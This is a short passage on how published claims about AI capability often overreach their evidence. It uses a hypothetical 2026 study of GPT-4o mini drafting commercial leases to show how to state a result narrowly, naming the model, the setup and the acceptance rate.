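The evidence behind many published claims doesn't support even the first version. Suppose a 2026 abstract concludes that "AI is not capable of drafting commercial leases", but the methods section describes testing only GPT-4o mini, with one prompt and no tools. Lawyers accepted 3 of its 60 drafts. This evidence supports a narrower sentence: "In March 2026, GPT-4o mini, with one prompt and no tools, produced acceptable drafts of 3 out of 60 commercial leases." A law firm could see from that sentence that the result has little bearing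 on Claude Fable 5.2 with a clause library.
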